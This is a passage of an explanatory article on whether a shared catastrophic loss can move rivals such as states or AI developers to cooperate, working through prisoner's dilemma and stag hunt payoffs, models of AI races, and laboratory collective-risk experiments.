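# Can Competitors Be Moved to Cooperate by a Shared Loss? Conditions and Evidence

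## How a shared loss changes the choices of rivals

A shared loss is harm that falls on all the rivals in a competition, whichever of them caused it. Two states in an arms race can stumble into a war that ruins both, and two companies hurrying to build a powerful AI system may release one that neither can control. Each rival has two basic choices, racing (pressing ahead despite the danger) and restraint (holding back to reduce it). Rivals often race even though the disaster would hurt them all. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why with simple arithmetic, which also shows when a shared loss would lead everyone to hold back.

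### Four payoffs and two games

The smallest useful model has two players who each choose once, between cooperating and defecting, without seeing the other's choice. Defecting means taking the choice that benefits oneself at the other's expense; in a race, that is racing while the other holds back. Each player attaches a number, a payoff, to each of the four ways things can turn out. The payoffs have traditional names:

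- T, the temptation, is the payoff for racing while the other holds back.
- R, the reward, goes to each player when both hold back.
- P, the punishment, goes to each player when both race.
- S, the sucker's payoff, goes to a player who holds back alone.

The order of the four payoffs determines the kind of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the highest, followed by R, P and S. Let the values be 5, 3, 1 and 0, and call the players A and B.

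| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for racing. So whatever B does, racing is A's best reply, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call a set of choices an equilibrium when each player's choice is a best reply to the others', and joint racing is the only equilibrium here.

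The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested bank robbers whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker made up the story to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had tried the game out in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, by persuading two colleagues to play it a hundred times. To see why defecting is the better choice in a single play, a player has to know only their own payoffs, not the other's character or plans. The game is bleak for the same reason, since even a player who is certain that the other will cooperate does better by defecting.

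If R is greater than T, the game becomes a stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at their post, while a hare runs past within reach of one of them. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) sets the value of a hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag at 4, and waiting for the stag alone at 0. Each hunter does best by hunting the same animal as the other, so the game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag.

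The hunters may still fail to get the stag. If q is the chance that the partner stays at their post, hunting stag is worth 4q on average, which beats the certain 3 from hunting hare only when q is above 75%. A hunter who puts q at 50% goes for the hare. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists some reasons for doubt: the other hunter might not understand the situation, might lack self-control when a rabbit appears, or might distrust some third member of the party. Voicing the suspicion makes things worse, because it gives the others more reason to expect the speaker to defect. The hunters lack assurance, which is enough confidence that the other will cooperate to make one's own cooperation worthwhile.

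Players in a prisoner's dilemma need different payoffs before they will cooperate, while players in a stag hunt need only different expectations of each other. Repeating the game is one way to change the payoffs. In an example from Skyrms, each round of a prisoner's dilemma has a 60% chance of being followed by another, and each player either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. Against a conditional cooperator, conditional cooperation earns 7.5 and constant defection earns 7. Against a constant defector, conditional cooperation earns 4 and constant defection earns 5. Each player now does best by matching the other's strategy, so the game has become a stag hunt and cooperation depends on trust. A shared loss can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, without any repetition.

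### Adding a disaster to the race

Keep the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and add a disaster that costs each side 10. If nobody races, it can't happen. If exactly one side races, its probability is p₁, and if both race, p₂. The players go by averages, so a 10% chance of losing 10 weighs as much as losing 1 for sure. (Real dangers rarely come with known probabilities, and some have a threshold, a point beyond which disaster happens or becomes likely, whose position nobody knows.) Writing L for the loss, A's payoffs become:

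| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R | S − p₁L |
| A races | T − p₁L | P − p₂L |

Each column gives a condition. In the left one, A does at least as well by holding back when R is no smaller than T − p₁L, or

p₁L ≥ T − R.

This is the restraint condition. A lone racer's expected loss from the danger it creates must be at least as large as its gain from racing alone. With the numbers above, T − R is 2 and L is 10, so p₁ must be at least 20%.

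In the right column, racing remains a best reply as long as P − p₂L is no smaller than S − p₁L, or

(p₂ − p₁)L ≤ P − S.

This racing condition compares the extra danger from a second racer with what that racer gains by not falling behind. Here P − S is 1, so the race can sustain itself if the second racer adds at most ten percentage points to the risk.

Three pairs of probabilities show how much hangs on these two comparisons.

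| p₁ and p₂ | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 3 | 4 | −0.5 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% and 35% | 3 | 2 | −2.5 | −3 | Stag hunt |
| 30% and 50% | 3 | 2 | −4 | −3 | Restraint always best |

At 10% and 15%, each side would lose twice the largest prize on offer in a disaster, and joint racing now has a negative payoff. Both sides still race, because racing alone beats joint restraint by 4 to 3, and racing against a racer beats holding back by −0.5 to −1. The danger makes the outcome worse without changing either side's best reply. Jervis argues that larger losses from mutual defection make cooperation more likely. They can in a repeated game, where they make a breakdown more harmful. In a single play, they don't change either side's choice until one of the two conditions no longer holds.

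At 30% and 35%, the restraint condition holds. A player who trusts the rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because racing would gain 2 but bring an expected loss of 3. The racing condition also holds, so joint racing remains an equilibrium, even though it leaves each side 5.5 worse off than joint restraint.

At 30% and 50%, that bad equilibrium disappears because the second racer adds more danger, although a lone racer creates the same danger as before. Suppose B is already racing, so A faces a 30% chance of disaster whatever A does. If joining the race raises that to 35%, A's expected loss grows by half a point, but A gains a full point by not falling behind, so A joins. If joining raises it to 50%, A's expected loss grows by 2 points for the same 1-point gain, so A stays out. A player whose rival is already racing has reason to weigh only the danger they would add themselves,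 however large the total. The familiar excuse that "if we don't build it, they will" is therefore sound only when the second builder adds little danger.

If a second racer adds no danger at all, the loss drops out of the comparison when the rival is already racing. With both probabilities at 30% and the loss raised from 10 to 1,000, racing against a racer is worth −299 and holding back is worth −300, so racing is still better by one point. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "cancellation effect", in which a loss that every player bears equally cancels out and deters nobody, whatever its size. In the example, this happens only when the rival races. Against a rival who holds back, one's own racing creates the entire danger, so a loss of 1,000 is an overwhelming reason not to start. A huge shared loss can therefore prevent a race from starting even if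 it would not stop one already under way.

Rivals can easily overlook the possibility that both hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, and it recommended building. It omitted the case in which neither built. Planners who leave out that case can't discover that they are in a stag hunt.

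In a fourth combination, 10% and 25%, racing is the best reply to restraint (4 against 3), but restraint is the best reply to racing (−1 against −1.5). Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Jervis warns that very high losses from mutual defection can push rivals into this game. The shared loss then gives both sides something to bargain with, but the bargaining is dangerous because each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down, so that the other has to.

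Other papers derive similar conditions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives, for two states, the loss at which each would pause if its rival paused and the loss at which it would pause even if its rival raced. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms over time and finds a similar three-way split, in which the only equilibrium is racing at low risk and restraint at high risk, while both are possible in between. Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, while Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call it a prisoner's dilemma (*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*).

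### How much assurance is enough

In the stag hunt at 30% and 35%, if A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q − 3(1 − q) from holding back and 2q − 2.5(1 − q) from racing. The two are equal when q is one-third, so A does better by holding back if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same.

The one-third threshold is much lower than the 75% in Skyrms's version because holding back gains A a full point over racing if B holds back too, and gives up only half a point if B races. The threshold is sensitive to the numbers chosen. If both probabilities are 21%, the restraint condition only just holds, and A needs to be about 91% sure that B will hold back. With the loss of 1,000 and both probabilities at 30%, A needs to be only a third of one percent sure. A larger loss can therefore help even where racing remains an equilibrium, because each side needs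 less confidence in the other to stop racing.

The fear of falling behind makes restraint harder. Suppose holding back alone were worth −5 before any disaster, instead of 0, because the winner of the race could dominate the loser. The restraint condition doesn't contain S, so the game at 30% and 35% is still a stag hunt, but A now needs to be about 85% sure that B will hold back. Jervis gives the example of a starving hunter, who is likely to grab the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, because he can't risk being wrong about them. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, correctly notes that a worse payoff for losing never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. The fear of losing can still make mutual restraint very hard to achieve.

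Cooperation is also harder with more rivals. If one rival racing ahead is enough to create the danger, and each of ten rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten do is only about 35%. Hume recognised this problem in the eighteenth century, writing that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand can't.

The theory specifies how confident a player must be in the others to hunt stag, but, as Skyrms points out, it doesn't explain how hunters who all expect each other to chase hares come to expect something else. In Skyrms's most hopeful models, stag hunters can find one another and avoid the rest. Rivals in a race mostly don't have that option. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, could not choose a more trustworthy superpower to compete with.

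### Both sides have to see the danger

So far A and B have agreed about the probabilities. Suppose instead that A believes 30% and 35%, while B believes 10% and 15%. On B's figures the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so B races whatever A does. A knows this and expects −2.5 from racing and −3 from holding back, so both race. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma makes the general point that if defecting is always best for just one of the two players, and the other knows it, the other may also have reason to defect. If A had believed 30% and 50%, A would have held back, but B would still have raced.

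The restraint condition depends on p₁ multiplied by L, so B can accept the 30% probability and still race. If B puts the loss at 5, its expected loss is 1.5, less than the 2 it would win by racing alone. Players act on the danger they perceive, whether or not their estimates are right. Roussel and colleagues make this point about AI, and Jervis made it about military security, observing that decision makers respond to the vulnerability they feel.

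Rivals who agree about the danger may still race if they misjudge each other's beliefs. Suppose A and B both put the chance of disaster at 30% if one of them races and 35% if both do, but each thinks the other's estimates are 10% and 15%. Each expects the other to race and therefore races too. The chance of disaster is then 35%, though both would have held back if they had known each other's estimates. Correcting that one mistake may not be enough. A may learn that B is worried but still suspect that B thinks A is a sceptic. A would then expect B to race in self-defence, and would do better to race too.

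The remedy is what philosophers and economists call common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference between private and common knowledge with a class waiting for a teacher. Each student may know that the teacher will be late and believe that nobody else does. Once one student says it aloud, they all know that the others know it too.

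Another example in the same entry shows that a public statement can change behaviour without telling anyone a new fact. Two diners have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both can already see, and says that a bell will ring repeatedly until everyone messy has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second. Each has worked out that the other would have wiped at the first ring if they had seen a clean face, so their own face must be messy.

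Abraham and colleagues apply the idea to states building advanced AI. Their model suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until the means of coordination rest on common knowledge of the global risks. Rivals probably don't need strict common knowledge. In the worked example, A can hold back even if it thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that B will do the same, and theorists have developed weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, for cases where certainty at every level isn't possible. But each rival does need some reason to think that the other can see its worry.

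### Seeing whether the other holds back

Rivals can also be confident of each other's restraint, without relying on trust, if one sees the other's move before choosing. Suppose A moves first and B responds. At 30% and 35%, B answers restraint with restraint (3 against 2) and racing with racing (−2.5 against −3). A can foresee this, so A is choosing between 3 and −2.5, and holds back.

At 10% and 15%, monitoring makes no difference. B races whatever A has done, so A gets −1 by holding back and −0.5 by racing, and races. Hume also described this problem, using two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today will have no reason to return it tomorrow, so the other doesn't offer it, and both lose their harvests. Monitoring can help rivals who already want to hold back together, but it can't by itself make them want to.

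Real races fall somewhere between rivals choosing without seeing each other's moves and rivals choosing in turn. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, ties the prospects of cooperation to how well actors can tell whether others are cooperating or defecting. Jervis recommends inspection where each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, and suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm and shows up early. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection can't reveal what a rival will want in ten years. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed period, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks ranks can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Verification, which means checking from outside that an actor does what it promised, therefore has to be quick as well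 as accurate.

A shared loss can lead rivals who start out racing to hold back together, under four conditions. Each condition can be tested and could fail in practice.

1. The loss is large enough. The danger that a lone racer creates has to outweigh what that racer would win.
2. Each side believes it. One rival who puts the danger too low can keep everyone racing.
3. Each side knows that the others believe it. This matters wherever a second racer adds little danger, since racing is then still the best reply to a rival who is expected to race.
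4. Each side can tell whether the others are holding back, and soon enough to respond.

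## Models of technology races in which everyone can lose

In the games described so far, each player chose once and the chance of disaster was fixed. Real technology races last for years. One rival may be ahead of the other, the danger grows as the technology advances, and much of the work happens in secret. Economists and political scientists have built models with these features, mostly with advanced AI in mind. In some models, rivals hold back more easily when each can see what the other is doing, while in others, knowing more about a rival makes the race more dangerous.

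### A race against a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Speed 0 is a pause and speed 1 is full speed. A firm's capability is its total past progress. Safety advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change. Safety here might represent research on keeping AI under control, or how well institutions have prepared.

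There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as capability exceeds safety by more. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing capability remains above the threshold until safety catches up.

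Firms race for profit. Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If both hold back to the speed of safety, nothing can go wrong, and each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) for every unit of its current profit. If both race forever, they are worth some other amount, R, which depends on how fast the hazard climbs. Fudenberg and Koh convert that climbing danger into a single figure, the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value:

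effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

Its size determines which outcomes are equilibria.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Both cutoffs contain 1 − g, the extra speed that a firm gets from racing. The lower cutoff measures how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both hold back. It includes no reward for getting ahead, the temptation payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm sees the other's speed and can match it immediately, so a firm that starts racing only starts a joint race. The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. The rival's progress will cut the firm's profits whether or not the firm races too, so the firm weighs the hazard against the whole return on its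 own progress, α, instead of α − β.

The worked example uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1 and gives an effective hazard of 0.9. Firms that start level get 0.4 each from joint restraint and 0.3448 each from joint racing, so both prefer restraint. Suppose instead that one firm has a small lead, with a capability of 0.20, equal to the level of safety, while its rival's capability is 0.10. If the leader slows to the pace of safety progress and the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then race, the leader gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get from never slowing down, because the brief period of safety doesn't fully make up for losing its lead.

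If the rival also holds back once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader. This is again a stag hunt, now played out over time, and the leader should slow down if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the rival will follow.

Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier in this model, since a firm gains less by getting ahead of a threshold that moves quickly. Greater patience and a larger hazard also make restraint easier. But fast safety research alone doesn't rule out a race. If the hazard rises linearly, racing is still an equilibrium at some levels of danger, even when safety moves at almost full speed.

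If capability starts far above safety, the leader keeps racing, because a pause would mean a long wait without growth while the danger remained. A shared loss that would have restrained the firms early on may therefore fail to stop them later. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their own profits, and they note that any concern for the harm to everyone else would make restraint easier.

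### Hidden progress

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the progress only at deployment, which is also when the profits and the danger begin. This restores the temptation payoff, because a firm that defects can race unseen for the whole delay. It then keeps its lead permanently, since neither firm can go faster than full speed.

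How much harm this does depends on the effective hazard. Below the lower cutoff, restraint was already impossible. Between the cutoffs, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers from the worked example and a constant hazard of 0.9 wherever capability exceeds safety, breaking ranks is worth 0.345 if there is no delay. It reaches 0.4, the value of restraint, when the delay is about 0.61 units of time, and any longer delay makes secret racing the better choice.

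Above the upper cutoff, restraint can hold however long the delay, because the danger is so great that a firm loses by racing even if its rival never retaliates. Joint racing is also possible at every delay, under a weaker test of equilibrium than the one used above. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so if two equally capable firms are racing, neither can reduce it by slowing down alone. A very large shared loss can keep secrecy from undermining restraint, but it doesn't guarantee that firms will restrain themselves in the first place.

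Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track progress inside the companies. Their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives some reason for caution about this. In its model, a firm that stops can't start again, and the danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

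Quicker news also tempts a firm to let its rival stop first and to follow only once the stop is confirmed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and when trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, where the temptation to wait matters most, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Faster monitoring can then make things worse at first, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. Early stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when monitoring is fast enough.

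### Knowing how capable a rival is

The best-known model of an AI race reaches a much gloomier conclusion about information. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

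A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. The table uses the model's formulas to show the chance of disaster with two teams, depending on what the teams know.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
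|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. When each knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, so a reckless team can win only if all the teams are weak. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader neglects safety whenever the runner-up is close behind. If capabilities vary widely, a close runner-up is more common than a field of weak teams, so the results in the top row get worse from left to right. In the bottom row, where enmity is lower and capability matters less, it is safer for teams to know all the capabilities than only their own.

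Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model of two states, a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead about 95%. As decisiveness grows without limit, the results converge on those of Armstrong and colleagues.

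In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At lower values, it tends to be safer. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete, and states that learn they are close gain little from cutting corners, because luck may decide the race anyway. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and to rise later. If so, publishing who is ahead becomes more dangerous as the technology develops.

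Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, perhaps hoping that the Americans would give up. The Americans couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind, and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, was public proof that the rivals were close in space technology, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

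A close race can be less dangerous than one in which a state lags behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can use what it has or wait until it understands the technology better, and each can see how much the other knows. A laggard that badly fears losing and has a fair chance of winning with an inferior version will gamble on it, but becomes more careful if it catches up. A laggard with little fear of losing or little chance of winning waits, and the danger rises when it draws level.

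Their model also shows that making a technology safer can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example with low enmity, two states are deciding whether to deploy the most powerful version of a technology they can build. If each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both always deploy it. Just above 17%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard holds off. A safety improvement that moves the risk from just above 17% to just below it removes the laggard's reason to wait, so the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements lower that chance, because both states would deploy the technology anyway.

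These models differ from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly in what players can do with what they know about their rivals. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each player sets its level of safety once, so it cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond to its corner-cutting. Knowing a rival's capability only helps a player work out how much it would gain by taking a risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see a rival slow down or speed up and respond, so each can hold back on the condition that the other does too. Knowing what a rival is doing therefore tends to help if the news arrives quickly and can still affect the outcome, while knowing how strong a rival is tends to harm when the race is close, enmity is high and a small lead would decide it.

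In practice, an inspector who confirms that a company has slowed down will probably also learn how near it is to the front. These modelling results favour inspections that report whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit and reveal as little as possible about its position.

Sharing the technology itself, by contrast, changes the prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models several AI labs that divide their computing power between customers, safety and research on stronger models. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger that its own work added. In the model, the labs then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan points out that real releases come late, leave things out and also reach foreign rivals,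 so they fall well short of this.

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But Stafford and colleagues warn that openness can give a laggard that had no hope of winning a reason to gamble.

### Which game describes AI?

The argument over whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt is mostly about whether a side would still race if it knew its rival was holding back. The answer depends on what each model assumes about the prize, the danger and the chance of winning.

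*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people at all mental tasks.) In this model, domination by a rival is an immediate threat, and losing control of AI is a more distant one. A state that pauses while its opponent races becomes less secure, so both sides cut safety to a minimum. But pausing alone is also harmful in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing must also be the better choice when the opponent has paused, and that condition holds here only because the model gives so little weight to the shared loss.

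*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Root (2026), starts with the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds sudden weapons breakthroughs, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry worse. Repetition helped in Skyrms's example, but it evidently can't be relied on when one side might strike first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI that escapes human control. In the other RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, the outcome also depends on how the perceived benefit of moving first compares with the perceived risks. Neither paper is much evidence that rivals would race despite a large danger they both recognised.

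In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin with the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing, then revise them.

| | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the revisions | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for a joint race because they think racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including AI takeover and preventive war. They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and a very fast race might leave no human in control of the result.

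Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in a narrow sense, because under the revised payoffs racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to look only at the order of the payoffs. If racing alone were worth even slightly less than 3, the game would be a stag hunt, though holding back would still require a great deal of trust.

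Their better argument is that a state can influence whether its rival races. Racing makes the rival more likely to race, while agreements and perhaps deterrence can make it less likely. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, since they consider that unrealistic. A supporter of racing would presumably say this is the case that matters.

Babic and Wong (2026) also arrive at a stag hunt in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, but by different reasoning. They argue that one country's use of an AI model doesn't use it up for others, although its owner can deny others access, and they associate goods of this kind with stag hunts. The stag is partly the profit from developing AI commercially together and partly the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other.

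This works reasonably well for trade in AI services. It works less well for military power, where one side's lead is the other side's loss even if the software can be copied freely. Knowing whether a good can be shared isn't enough to tell whether a competitor does better by racing alone than by cooperating. Babic and Wong reach a hopeful conclusion largely because they assume a different prize.

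The LessWrong post mentioned earlier, from August 2026, makes its case for a stag hunt with explicit arithmetic. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster, and p the chance that whoever builds the technology causes one. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. Racing alone is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

p > W / (W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once p passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, and a leader who hoped that AI would cure ageing might well weigh the two equally.

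The formula doesn't include how bad losing is or the odds of winning a joint race, but both affect how sure a side must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose that losing is as bad as winning is good, disaster is nine times as bad as losing, and the two sides would have equal chances in a joint race. If p is 11%, the game is a stag hunt, but a side needs to be about 90% sure that its rival will hold back. If p is 20%, it needs to be about 44% sure.

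The post also assumes that only the winner's system can cause the disaster. A second racer then adds no danger, so the cancellation effect means that both sides racing remains an equilibrium unless disaster is certain. This result may not hold if a loser's system could also cause the disaster.

The models also differ in what happens when both sides pause. In the forum argument, nobody builds the technology during a pause, and a lone racer is sure to get there first. Roussel and colleagues assume that somebody eventually wins even if both states pause. In their model, racing against a paused rival improves a state's odds, but by less when the technology is more uncertain. For two states that start level, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% if uncertainty is low (0.15 on their scale), but only to 54% if it is high (1). The gain from racing, before counting any danger, is that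 increase multiplied by the size of the winner's advantage. A much smaller loss is therefore enough to deter a lone racer when nobody knows which approach will succeed.

None of these papers shows that AI competition is only a prisoner's dilemma or only a stag hunt. The same two rivals could be in a prisoner's dilemma while the technology is weak and the risk seems small, and in a stag hunt once the risk has grown.

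Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once a market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

### Payoffs that nobody has measured

A model can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but not whether those payoffs are realistic. Nobody has observed what a decisive lead in AI would be worth, or how likely a hurried developer is to lose control of its system. Modellers therefore have to choose these numbers, and the results can be sensitive to the choice.

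In Gan's main scenario, three labs race through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, and Gan describes them as illustrations, not estimates. The scenario also assumes that the labs spend half their computing power on capability research, so Gan sets the strength of the contest for the prize at the level that produces this result in the model. Under a common rule, the same labs would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

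The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%, which changes how much a government could achieve by shrinking the prize. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months, the model can't reproduce the scenario, because no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed speed.

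Gan also finds that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Their response depends on the form of the prize, which is again an assumption.

The models also assume that players work out their best replies and act on them. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption because the experimenter sets the payoffs, pays them in real money, and can observe whether people who face a known shared loss hold back.

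## Laboratory experiments on avoiding a common disaster

Much of the laboratory work on shared losses uses the collective-risk game, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008 to model the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. A group must pay a target sum into a common fund by the end of the game. If it falls short, every member will probably lose their remaining money, including those who paid their share. Paying corresponds to restraint, since it costs the payer money and lowers the danger for everyone, while keeping the money corresponds to racing.

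### The collective-risk game

In the original experiment, six students started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, they chose simultaneously, without talking, whether to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the group reached the target of €120, or €20 each, the players kept the rest of their money and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same game as its baseline. If the group fell short, the players had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, set by the researchers, of losing all their remaining money.

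Ten groups played at each probability. Five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

Only the 90% version tests whether people will cooperate to avoid a loss that is clearly worth avoiding, and half the groups in it missed the target. A player who pays €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps €4 on average at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So the groups at 10% were better off not paying, and those at 50% had nothing to gain on average by reaching the target.

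That is a surprisingly poor result, because the 90% version is a stag hunt that needs very little assurance. Suppose each player had to pay everything at once. If the other five pay €20 each, a player who does the same keeps €20, while one who pays nothing keeps €4 on average. If the others pay nothing, a player who pays €20 keeps €2 on average, while one who pays nothing still keeps €4. A player therefore does better by paying if the chance that the others will pay is above one in nine.

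Cooperation is difficult because the players can divide the €120 in many ways. If one player pays nothing, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each and keep €16, which is much better than €4. If two pay nothing, the other four can reach it by paying €30 each. Three non-payers are too many, because the other three would have to pay all their money. A player who expects the others to cover their share does best by paying nothing, so the stag hunt contains a game of Chicken.

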